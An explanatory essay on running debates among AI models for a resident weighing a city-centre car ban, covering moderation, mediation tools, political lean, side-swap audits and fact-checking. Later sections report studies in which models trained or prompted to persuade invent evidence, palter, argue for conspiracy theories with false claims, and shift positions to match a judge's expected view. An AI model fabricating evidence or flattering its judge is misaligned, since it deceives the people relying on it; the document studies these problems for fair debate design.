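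The most useful finding for a moderator is how participants said they felt when the host pointed out, by name, that the chatbots all agreed. One briefly felt like an outsider, and another felt like "the odd one out". Debaters with different positions won't all agree, but two of the three in the car-ban debate want to change the present arrangement, so a resident who likes things as they are will hear two of the three models argue against her. The moderator shouldn't add to this by announcing that "two of our three speakers agree", since the organiser chose how many speakers each view would have.

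A chatbot that contradicts the user can still be useful. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. One chatbot always opposed the student, one always agreed and one gave arguments for both sides. Afterwards, 59% of the students who had the opposing chatbot changed their stated position, compared with 33% for the agreeing chatbot and 31% for the balanced one. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. The paper's summary table also lists the difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots as significant, but it was not significant in the test reported in the text.

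These figures overstate persuasion. A move from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change, and a third of the students changed position even after talking to a chatbot that agreed with everything they said. There was no comparison group without a chatbot, so it is unclear how many students would have changed position anyway.

Students trusted the opposing chatbot less than the balanced one, with average ratings of 4.56 and 5.49 out of 7. This was partly because the opposing chatbot had to disagree with whatever the student said, so it switched sides when the student did. One student called it unreliable for this reason. Debaters with assigned positions avoid this problem because they can keep their positions when the resident changes her mind. The chatbots also affected how students later talked to a person who disagreed with them. After talking to the agreeing chatbot, students expressed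 agreement in 49% of exchanges, compared with 31% after talking to the opposing one.

The resident could argue for what she believes or play devil's advocate. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) assigned 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view on an issue such as postal voting. Most argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side, and 58 wrote an essay instead. The researchers measured polarisation mainly as the gap between people's opinions of those who shared their view and those who didn't.

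Among those who talked to the chatbot, arguing their own side narrowed this gap more than playing devil's advocate did, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). It also moved people further towards the opposing position. Zhu and colleagues had expected the reverse, based on classroom research. They suggest that people arguing their own side hear the chatbot's best case against it, while devil's advocates hear an articulate defence of what they already believe.

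Devil's advocates did better when the chatbot looked for common ground than when it tried to win. The chatbot's style made no clear difference for people arguing their own side. Two weeks later, devil's advocates also scored slightly higher on a test of perspective-taking, but the analysis was exploratory and a third of the participants had dropped out by then. The narrower gap had widened again by the second session, although that session covered a different issue.

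If the debate is meant to inform the resident, she should probably say what she really thinks and let the debaters argue against it. Making her switch sides makes more sense in a tool for practising argument, since arguing for a view she rejects is itself a skill.

### Models that mediate between people

A model can also mediate between people who disagree, without arguing for any position itself. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how the best-known example, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, works. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts a number of statements (32, for example) that the whole group might accept. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The program counts the predicted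 rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statement. Members then write criticisms of it, and the machine produces a revised statement in the same way.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a little over 56% preferred them, a modest lead. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The simulated election contributed more to this success than the drafting did. After the round of criticism, the machine tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight.

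For the car-ban motion, a mediator might produce a statement that the city should cut traffic without stranding people who work at night. Nearly every resident could sign that, but the council would still not know whether to ban cars or charge for them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports a more basic objection from Volpe, that aiming for consensus may conflict with letting people reason freely together. A debate sharpens the choice but does nothing to find a compromise. A city could use both, with a debate to set out the options and a mediator to look for terms that residents can accept.

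The Habermas Machine works from written opinions and doesn't manage live conversations. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested models that do. In two studies with 879 people, groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among charities, with a real $7,200 at stake. Model facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. People still preferred having one, mainly because they said it made the discussion more inclusive, but participation was no more equal. The ratings of ArgsBase could similarly reflect how a discussion feels rather than what happens in it.

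The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants trusted the process more under the same conditions. Five minutes is very short, and a better facilitator might need longer to help. Still, a moderator can evidently influence an outcome without stating an opinion, so the moderator in the car-ban debate should write as little as possible. It can sort questions and point out unclear terms, but it should not suggest what to discuss next.

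A model may be more useful before the discussion starts. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) randomly assigned 1,173 people in 391 groups to prepare with a chatbot, reflect alone or do neither. The chatbot helped people organise their own thoughts without pushing them in any direction. Discussion quality was 0.31 standard deviations higher in groups that had used it than in groups that had done neither, and 0.27 higher than in groups whose members had reflected alone. The benefit was greatest in groups that disagreed. These were discussions between people, so the result may not apply to a debate among models, but a minute's reflection is easy to include.

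### A schedule for three debaters and one resident

The following schedule for the car-ban debate combines simultaneous openings, rotating rebuttals and reserved turns for the resident.

| Step | Who writes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resident | Notes her view and main worry, which the debaters do not see |
| 2 | All three debaters at once | Openings, 150 words each |
| 3 | Resident | Asks, objects or passes |
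| 4 | Ban, charge, status quo | First rebuttals, 100 words each |
| 5 | Resident | Asks, objects or passes |
| 6 | Charge, status quo, ban | Second rebuttals, 100 words each |
| 7 | Resident | Her question about the nurse comes up |
| 8 | All three debaters at once | Answers, 80 words each |
| 9 | Status quo, ban, charge | Third rebuttals, 100 words each |
| 10 | Resident | Asks, objects or passes |
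| 11 | All three debaters at once | Closings, 100 words each |
| 12 | Resident | Rereads her note and writes down what has changed |

Each debater speaks first in one round of rebuttals, second in another and last in a third. The program shows the simultaneous speeches in random order. With one interjection, the debaters write at most 1,890 words, which take about eight minutes to read, and each further interjection adds about a minute of reading. In the rebuttals, the debater for the charge twice speaks straight after the debater for the ban and never straight after the debater for the status quo. Running the debate again with the orders reversed would correct this imbalance.

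Hiding the resident's note stops the debaters from tailoring their cases to her from the start. The program should also wait for her to finish reading a speech before it generates the next one. Otherwise the models, which write much faster than she reads, will finish the debate before she can ask anything.

The resident can type in the text box at any point in the debate. Suppose she types her question about the nurse while reading the charge debater's second rebuttal. If she had asked what "the centre" means, the moderator would have answered at once from the agreed definitions. Her question is about the merits, so the program holds it until step 7, at most 200 words later. If the program released it immediately, the debaters for the status quo and the ban could use it in their rebuttals, while the debater for the charge, who has just spoken, would have to wait a whole round to respond.

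A moderator choosing the most suitable speaker would probably send the question to the debater arguing for the ban. That debater would get extra space and face all the awkward scrutiny, and the resident wouldn't learn how the nurse would fare under the other two positions. The code therefore sends the resident's exact words to all three debaters and asks each how the nurse would get home under its position and who would pay.

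The debater for the ban can point out that taxis are exempt, but must say who would pay the fare and can't invent an exemption for hospital staff. The debater for the charge can say that she could still drive for £10, which is a larger share of a nurse's pay than of a surgeon's. The debater for the status quo can say that she would drive home free, but a colleague without a car would be no better off than now. The code checks that all three have replied within the limit. If one has dodged the question, the moderator asks it once more. If the debater dodges again, the screen shows that it gave no answer. The resident can then press any one debater further, and the other two get the same number of extra words.

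The question also exposes a gap in the definitions. If the nurse's shift runs past midnight, she might owe £10 or £20, depending on when the charging day ends. The debater for the charge will naturally assume £10 and its opponents £20, so the moderator asks the resident to choose. The program adds her choice to all three debaters' instructions before the third rebuttals.

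## Testing whether each side is argued at full strength

The schedule gives all three debaters the same number of words, but they may not use them equally well. Suppose the debater for the ban fills its opening with arguments about air quality, road deaths and quieter streets, while the debater for the status quo uses 60 of its 150 words to admit that traffic is a serious problem. The resident would probably conclude that the case for the status quo is weak. She might be right, or the model might have argued that position badly.

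This one-sidedness has several possible causes. A model's training text may contain more and better arguments for one position. The wording of the motion may favour a side. Developers also train models to be careful about politics, and a model may be more careful with some positions than with others. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company trains Claude to have, and one of them rules out rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", which is close to what a debater is asked to produce.

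An outright refusal is easy to spot, but hedging is harder to notice. A single "however" looks reasonable, and only a comparison shows that one side's case has four of them and the other's has none. A debater may also offer thinner evidence, leave its best argument until last, or gradually move away from its assigned position. One debate won't show whether the model usually argues a side weakly or did so by chance, so the organiser has to run each side many times.

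### Drift towards the prior lean

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that debaters drift towards a model's prior lean in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They had GPT-3.5 play a Republican, a Democrat and a "default" debater whose only instruction was "You are an American". The default debater's views stood in for the model's prior lean. The topics were gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Before the debate and after each round, every debater rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. These ratings were kept out of the transcript so that they could not affect the rest of the debate.

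Across 40 debates per topic, the default debater hardly moved, and the Democrat and Republican moved towards it. On three topics the default debater started closer to the Democrat, so the Republican moved the most. On illegal immigration, where it favoured neither party, both partisans moved towards the middle. Most of the movement came in the first round.

The drift continued when Taubenfeld and colleagues removed the default debater, and even pairs of Republicans became more moderate, so accommodating a moderate opponent doesn't fully explain it. The researchers then changed the model's own political lean, using Mistral 7B. They had it answer 100 political questions 20 times each as a Republican, then trained it on those answers. Debaters built on the retrained model shifted towards Republican views, although their instructions hadn't changed. This is the most convincing part of the work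 because only the model's lean was different.

The car-ban debaters may not drift as much. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and it was playing people, who are allowed to change their minds, with no instruction against conceding. The debaters also rated themselves, and Taubenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings may not match what the debaters said in the conversation.

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, from June 2025, replaced those ratings with scores from a separate model, which read each speech. The researchers tested five other models in ten-round debates. The Republicans again moved towards the other debaters, while the Democrats and neutrals stayed near their starting points. This is better evidence, but the scores may themselves be biased, because the scoring model was Mistral 7B, one of the models in which Taubenfeld and colleagues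 had found the drift. The instructions for the closing statement also asked debaters to reflect any shift in opinion, which encourages them to express one. The two studies' results also differ for like-minded debaters, who sometimes hardened each other's views in the later study.

The 2025 study also found that debaters' attitudes changed when they knew one another's gender. Female Republicans, for example, became less polarised in mostly male groups. The prompt for a debater supporting the car ban should therefore assign a position without adding biographical details.

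To check for drift, the organiser can remove the labels from the opening and closing speeches, shuffle them, and ask readers which position each one defends. In the car-ban debate, the debater for the ban is likely to drift towards the charge. If it ends by calling a charge "a sensible first step", it has changed sides. Repeating its instructions before every speech may not prevent this, since Taubenfeld and colleagues did so and their debaters still drifted. An explicit rule against conceding seems more promising, but the organiser still has to check that it works.

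### When a model argues against its own lean

A debater that keeps to its assigned position may still argue it less well than it would argue the other side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured which position each model leaned towards before the debates. They asked each question five times, took the most common answer, and then asked again in different words. If any of the four models changed its answer after the rewording, they dropped the question, which left 145 of 300. Every pair of models then debated each question, and in the simultaneous debates each model argued both positions. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. All four debaters were more persuasive when defending the position they leaned towards.

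The researchers also had GPT-5-chat compare single arguments that the same model had written for and against its own lean. This time the result reversed, and GPT-5-chat more often preferred the arguments against the lean. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence. These arguments also attacked the opponent more.

Carro and colleagues suggest that both results could have the same cause as in people, for whom lying takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories. Readers may mistake the elaboration for quality. The researchers doubt how far this applies to models, and it seems more likely that the two results reflect different judges doing different tasks. GPT-5-chat compared isolated arguments using fixed criteria, while Haiku picked the winner of a whole debate, which leaves more room for its own view of the question. In the simultaneous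 debates, Haiku chose the same position in 84.5% of its verdicts on a question, whichever models were arguing. If Haiku shares the debaters' leans, a model defending its own lean is usually defending Haiku's too, so it can win with weaker arguments.

Some positions may also be easier to defend, since the questions included moral dilemmas with a fairly obvious answer. A debater on the obvious side can state its case briefly and win. Its opponent has to give evidence and attack the other side's case, which is the pattern GPT-5-chat found. If so, the models may have argued at full strength even against the positions they leaned toward.

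So an organiser shouldn't treat a low win rate as proof that a model is arguing a position at less than full strength, and should have someone rate the arguments separately. Neither result shows how people would react, because both judges were models.

Carro and colleagues also described the judge's character to models, then let them choose which position to defend. When the judge seemed likely to disagree with the position a model leaned toward, the model often switched to the judge's side. The car-ban debaters can't switch, but if they could read the resident's opening note, they might soften a case they expect her to dislike.

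### Emphasis

A model can mention every argument and still favour one side by giving its arguments more space and prominence. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) tested eight models for this on 28 contested topics. They used an existing list of 243 key points, written by a professional debater, with similar numbers for and against each proposal. They asked each model neutral questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, and limited the answers to 50, 100, 150, 200 or 1,000 words or set no limit. A model judge checked which key points each answer asserted, which it raised only to dismiss, and which it left out.

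The researchers calculated three main measures from this. Coverage is the share of key points that the answers assert. Priority depends on which points remain in the answers as the word limit shrinks, because a model that still makes a point in 50 words presumably treats it as essential. Elaboration is the share of the words devoted to each point. If a sentence makes two points at once, the method splits the shared words between them.

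All eight models leaned libertarian on social questions and left on economic ones by every measure. The average priority score was +0.30 on the social scale and +0.18 on the economic one. A model that treated all the key points alike would have scored +0.04 and +0.06, because the list of key points is slightly uneven. Grok 4 was a near-exception, since its coverage of economic arguments leaned left, but a little less than the list did.

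Order and tone mostly favored the libertarian side as well. Answers opened with a libertarian argument 62.5% of the time. Of the answers that opened with an authoritarian argument, 9.6% raised it only to dismiss it, compared with 2.0% of those that opened with a libertarian one. The economic results are less certain because only nine topics had a clear left and right side. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan also measured emphasis and not soundness, so they can't rule out that a model stressed an argument because it was a good one.

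These were answers to neutral questions, so they are most relevant to the moderator's summaries. A debater is told to take a side, but it may still come up more readily with the arguments that the model usually puts first. None of the eight models asserted more than 58.4% of the key points, even with 1,000 words available.

The organiser can use the same method on the debaters. Before the test, supporters of the ban, the charge and the status quo each list the main points for their position, perhaps six per list. The model then writes 20 openings for each position. If the openings for the ban include five of the six points on average and those for the status quo include three, the model is leaving out half the points that supporters of the status quo consider important. The count doesn't measure how well the model argues the points it includes, so someone still has to read the openings.

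### The pull towards "pro"

Some one-sidedness seems to depend on which side is proposing something. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write passages supporting, opposing and neutrally describing positions on 14 topics in 16 languages. A model judge compared 12,318 pairs of supporting and opposing passages and flagged 14.5% as uneven. The uneven pairs favoured the "pro" side 11.5 times as often as the "con" side. "Pro" means whatever the prompt asked the model to support, such as environmental policies or security measures, so it doesn't correspond to one political party.

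The models refused only about 1% of all requests, but they refused to write the opposing case 2.86 times as often as the supporting one. They also hedged the opposing case more, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. In every model, the imbalance was worst on gender, immigration and climate change.

The measured rate of uneven pairs depends heavily on the judge. On the same sample, Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of pairs even-handed and GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2% even-handed, and nobody compared either judge's grades with human grades. The judges agreed on the direction of the imbalance, so that finding is more reliable than the estimate of its size. Results also varied widely by the model that wrote the pairs. Gemini rated 99.6% of its own pairs even-handed, compared with 69.2% of Aya Expanse's. Although Gemini was grading its own work, the other two judges graded its pairs about as generously.

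An earlier benchmark, *MILLSTONE*, found a similar lean when models chose sides themselves. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) took 107 disputed issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, reworded them neutrally and asked models to pick a side. In the five models that answered the full set, "pro" answers outnumbered "con" answers on 57.7% to 78.8% of the issues, depending on the model. With only about a hundred issues, the lowest figure could be due to chance, but the highest could not.

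It's less clear why models lean toward the "yes" side. They may prefer saying yes, or editors may tend to frame popular ideas as proposals. The second explanation is also a concern for the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, where models had to oppose things like "democratic governance" and "medical services", which few people could argue against with much enthusiasm.

In the car-ban debate, the organiser can test whether the wording of the motion affects the strength of each case by reversing it. "The city should ban private cars from its centre" becomes "The city should keep its centre open to private cars", and the definitions stay the same. The debater for the ban now opposes the motion. If its case gets weaker, the wording is at least partly responsible. The simplest remedy is to leave the motion out of the debaters' instructions and tell each one to argue for its own position, whether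 that is a centre without private cars, a £10 charge or free access.

The exact wording of a prompt affects neutral passages too. Amayuelas and colleagues also measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its own cases for and against. Differences among prompts on the same topic, in the same language and to the same model accounted for 88% of the variation. Language accounted for most of the rest, about five times as much as the choice of model. On public transport, for example, there was a wide gap between Chinese and Portuguese. A platform that offers debates in several languages therefore has to test each language with many differently worded prompts.

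Refusals may be the easiest fault to fix. In Triedman and Shmatikov's tests, Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time, but it stopped refusing once the prompt contained arguments, even evenly balanced ones. Giving the car-ban debaters a shared collection of documents may have the same effect. The collection has to be balanced, though, because one document can greatly change a model's answers. Llama 3.1 405B always opposed the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, after reading only arguments against it, but opposed it 6.7% of the time when one argument in favour was added.

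### What the companies test

Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of prompts that request the same kind of help from opposite political sides. For example, one prompt might request a persuasive essay in favour of a policy and the other an essay against it. The 2025 version has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, covering stories, jokes and analysis as well as essays. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair on whether the two responses were similarly deep, engaged and well supported. It separately recorded whether responses acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

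Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The small differences at the top mean little, because Anthropic ran its own models with the standing instructions they have on its website but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and it says such instructions can noticeably affect the result. These models are now out of date, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still includes a section on political even-handedness.

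GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders agreed on only 85% in a similar exercise, which somewhat eases the worry that using a model as the grader is circular. But graders can agree and still be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt had asked. That is about the worst mistake a grader can make in a debate, because a polite overview of the traffic problem is no use to the resident if she was promised the best case for leaving things alone.

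The scores for acknowledging opposing views also have to be interpreted differently for debaters. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of its responses, the highest rate reported. This is good when someone asks a chatbot for help with a political question, but it wastes words in a debate, where opponents will supply the objections. It is also unfair if only one side does it.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, which range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. A model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Bias scores for the GPT-5 models were about 30% lower than for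 their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts increased bias more than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI doesn't penalise one-sided coverage that the user asked for, so a good score doesn't measure how well a model argues an assigned position. The method is better suited to testing the moderator. A resident might ask "Why does the council hate drivers?" or "Why are drivers allowed to poison our children?", and the moderator should relay both questions with equal care.

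Anthropic's test is closer to what a debate needs, but it covers only one response to one short prompt. A model could write an excellent opening speech for each side and still start conceding in the second round. An organiser who borrows the method should apply it to whole debates on the actual motion, with the same model and instructions the public will get.

### When one case really is better

A difference between the sides, which all of these tests treat as a warning sign, can also reflect the evidence. If the evidence for cleaner air is strong and the evidence that shops would suffer is weak, honest speeches for the two sides will not be equally well supported. A model could make them equally well supported only by inventing evidence of harm to shops or withholding evidence of cleaner air.

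Han (2026), in *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, offers a way to investigate a difference between explanations before calling it bias. In one example, colleagues keep interrupting an employee in meetings. First, the model explains why this happens twice, with only the employee's race changed. Next, the prompts replace race with a description of the employee's standing, such as whether colleagues usually accept the employee's authority. Finally, the prompts restore the racial labels and add evidence for or against a particular explanation. The model may be following a script associated with race if its explanations differ only when the labels are present, but it may be reasoning properly if they differ because the evidence does.

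In 12 of 32 such sets, an apparent difference in GPT-5.1's explanations looked less solid after the further tests. The prototype was small. People also found the differences hard to judge, and a second reader broadly supported the first's interpretation in only 8 of 20 reviewed cases.

To check whether each side is argued at full strength, an organiser can run a private test in which the debaters receive an invented study showing that shop sales fell by 10% after a car ban, and then a version in which sales rose by 10%. The case for the status quo should be clearly stronger with the first version. If it is equally weak with both, something other than the evidence is weakening it.

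A serious objection to letting models argue unequally is that a model could pass off its existing bias as a judgment that one position deserves a weaker speech. Forcing the speeches to be equally convincing would be worse, because it would build false balance into the debate. A sensible target is equal effort, which means arguing each side with the same willingness, searching equally hard for evidence and avoiding needless concessions on both sides, even if one speech turns out weaker. A debater should qualify a claim only when it can name the reason, such as the poll of economists on congestion charges, so that the resident can check it.

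Anthropic says Claude should describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. A good way to test this is to show supporters of the status quo several cases for their position, some written by the model and some by people who agree with them, without saying which is which. If they consistently rank the model's cases last, the model is either making too little effort or lacks knowledge of the arguments.

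### A side-swap audit

A side swap compares two models by having them exchange positions. Suppose Model A and Model B debate the car ban 40 times, and the only options are the ban and the status quo. A argues for the ban in 20 debates, and B does in the other 20. Each side speaks first in 10 of the debates in each set, so that speaking order doesn't favor either position. A wins 14 debates when arguing for the ban and 8 when arguing against it.

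| Who argues for the ban | Ban wins | Status quo wins |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 14 | 6 |
| Model B | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 26 | 14 |

The side arguing for the ban wins 26 of the 40 debates, or 65%, and both models do better when they argue that side. A's overall record doesn't show this imbalance. A wins 22 of 40, or 55%, which makes the two models look evenly matched and the debates look fair.

With only 40 debates, both win rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for A's win rate runs from about 40% to 69%, so A could be the weaker model. For the ban it runs from about 50% to 78%. If each side were equally likely to win, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would occur about 8% of the time, so the result only justifies running more debates. If the ban's true win rate is 65%, the organiser needs about 85 debates for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage. If A's true win rate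 is 55%, confirming that A is better would take nearly 800 debates.

More debates still won't explain the advantage. To see why, it helps to use log-odds, the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses, because on that scale separate advantages can simply add up. Let *a* be A's advantage over B, and *s* the advantage of arguing for the ban. When A argues for the ban, the log-odds of the ban winning are *s* + *a*, and when B does, they are *s* − *a*:

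- *s* + *a* = ln(14/6) = 0.85
- *s* − *a* = ln(12/8) = 0.41

Solving these gives *s* = 0.63 and *a* = 0.22. The swap has separated the models' skill from the side's advantage, but *s* is the sum of the ban's merit, any bias of the judge towards it, and any tendency of both models to argue for it better. The ban could have the stronger case before an impartial judge, with merit at 0.63 and the rest at zero. Or the cases could be equally good and the judge biased by 0.63. Both explanations predict the same 14 and 12 wins, so even 10,000 debates would not distinguish them.

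The organiser has to change something other than the models' positions. The obvious first change is the judge, since model judges can be biased too. If the ban's advantage disappears with a panel that includes both motorists and supporters of the ban, the first judge was probably biased. If the advantage remains, the ban may have the better case, or the debating models may share a bias towards it.

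Letting each model debate itself partly answers the question. Suppose the ban wins 16 of 20 debates when A argues both sides and 10 of 20 when B does. Then A seems to favour the ban more than B does, though with so few debates the organiser should repeat the test before dropping A. This matters for the resident's debate, in which one model argues every position and there is no second model to swap sides with. The test would still miss a lean that A and B share, and Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's results suggest that shared leans are common.

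The organiser can test for a bias that both models share by asking people who support the status quo to write the case for it. The model then debates against that case instead of its own version. If the ban's win rate falls from 65% to 50% with the same judge, both models were probably arguing the status quo too weakly. The organiser can then add the missing arguments to the shared documents and run the audit again. With three positions there are three pairs to test, so a full round at 40 debates per pair takes 120 debates.

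## Checking the facts that debaters assert

A debater can make a weak case sound strong by inventing evidence. A side-swap audit won't reveal this, because it only counts wins.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, showed how rewarding a model for winning encourages it to invent claims. Using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey, they gave a small language model the role of prosecutor, a fixed list of evidence, and three turns to persuade a larger model playing a juror. Training rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for how much it raised the juror's belief in a conviction. With a sceptical juror, the prosecutor invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six after 100 training steps.

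Nobody had told the prosecutor to lie. False claims were among the tactics most strongly associated with a large rise in belief, but so were some honest tactics, such as appeals to logic, and both were rewarded in the same way. Some of the false claims seem to have been mistakes. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether claims they had invented were true, the models judged more of them true while playing the prosecutor than when asked outside the trial.

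Telling a debater to check itself is therefore weak protection. Wei and colleagues trained the models to spot invented evidence. The models became almost perfect at it but used about as many dishonest tactics as before. Penalising those tactics cut them by more than half, although the models then gained less persuasive power from training. The car-ban debaters have instructions to win but no training in persuasion, so they would probably invent less.

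The 2018 debate proposal relies on the opponent to expose falsehoods, but the opponent may not do so. An opponent running on the same model may make the same mistake. Refuting a claim also takes more space than making one. "Traffic deaths halved" is three words, and explaining what is wrong with it could take up half of a 100-word rebuttal. Sometimes an opponent has no reason to object. An exaggerated pollution figure helps both the debater for the ban and the debater for the charge, so only the debater for the status quo has a reason to challenge it. The organiser should also forbid new factual claims in closings, because all three debaters write them at once and nobody can answer a false claim that first appears there.

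### More claims, less accuracy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 models and 707 political positions. In most cases, a participant discussed one position with a model that tried to persuade them to agree with it. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

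The models ranged from very small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced in spring 2025. Each received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Six others prescribed a strategy: presenting facts and evidence, telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, describing what other people think, drawing out the listener's views before arguing, or using the rhetoric of parliamentary debate. The eighth described all six strategies and let the model choose.

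The prompt to present facts worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. Prompts to appeal to moral values or draw out the listener's views did worse than the basic prompt. Across the eight prompts, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Accuracy usually fell as persuasion rose. The table compares four changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, in percentage points.

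| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting for facts | +2.3 (all models) | −16 (GPT-4o of March 2025) |
| Newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 (open models) | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |

Other changes mattered less. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points of persuasion, and giving it information about the listener added 0.4.

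The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, which would be far too many for an opponent to answer in 100 words. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

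LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) overstates the result when it says that the most persuasive arguments tend to be the least accurate. The researchers compared models, prompts and training methods, not individual arguments. The false claims may also have accompanied the persuasion without causing it, a distinction made by Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. If inaccuracy is mostly a by-product of making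 many claims, an organiser can remove false claims without weakening the debaters much.

All these accuracy figures come from a model. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted anything above 50 as accurate. By this standard, 81% of the claims were accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also scored 198 messages, and their average scores correlated with the model's at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

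That correlation is good enough for comparing prompts over thousands of conversations, where many individual errors cancel out. It is weaker evidence that a verdict on a single claim, shown to one resident, will be right. The correlation compared average scores for whole messages, all written by the same model. The researchers also chose messages ranging evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. A checker that scored every message exactly ten points below the professionals would still correlate perfectly with them.

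### When an assigned position is false

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested the effect of a model arguing for an almost certainly untrue claim. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. In three of the experiments, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence.

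The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the conspiracy and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Standard GPT-4o was about as persuasive in the second experiment, with shifts of 11.9 and 12.9 points. The difference between the two directions was not statistically significant in either experiment. In the first experiment, 16% of participants shifted by 40 points or more when the model argued against a conspiracy, compared with 7% when it argued for one. But participants rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger and more informative.

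In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for a conspiracy now raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0. Of the claims the model made for conspiracies, 5.9% were clearly false, down from 22.8% in the second experiment. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the conspiracy as instructed. It often argued against the conspiracy instead, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

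The third experiment used a separate sample of participants, who were about 11 years younger on average than those in the first two, so the comparison is not randomised. Still, arguments against conspiracies worked about equally well in all three experiments, which suggests that the instruction caused the difference. The remaining 4.6 points are harder to remove. Costello and colleagues attribute them to "paltering", the use of true statements to mislead.

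The fourth experiment compared newer models, all since superseded, and again allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracies by 16 to 23 points, and between 41% and 89% of their claims for conspiracies were false. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy regardless of its instructions, and lowered belief by 14 points. An organiser therefore can't assume that a leading model will refuse to invent evidence, and needs to test the one they plan to use.

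Corrections worked well. After a model argued for a conspiracy theory, participants read a warning that it might have used false information, then talked to a second model that rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending slightly below its level before the first model's argument.

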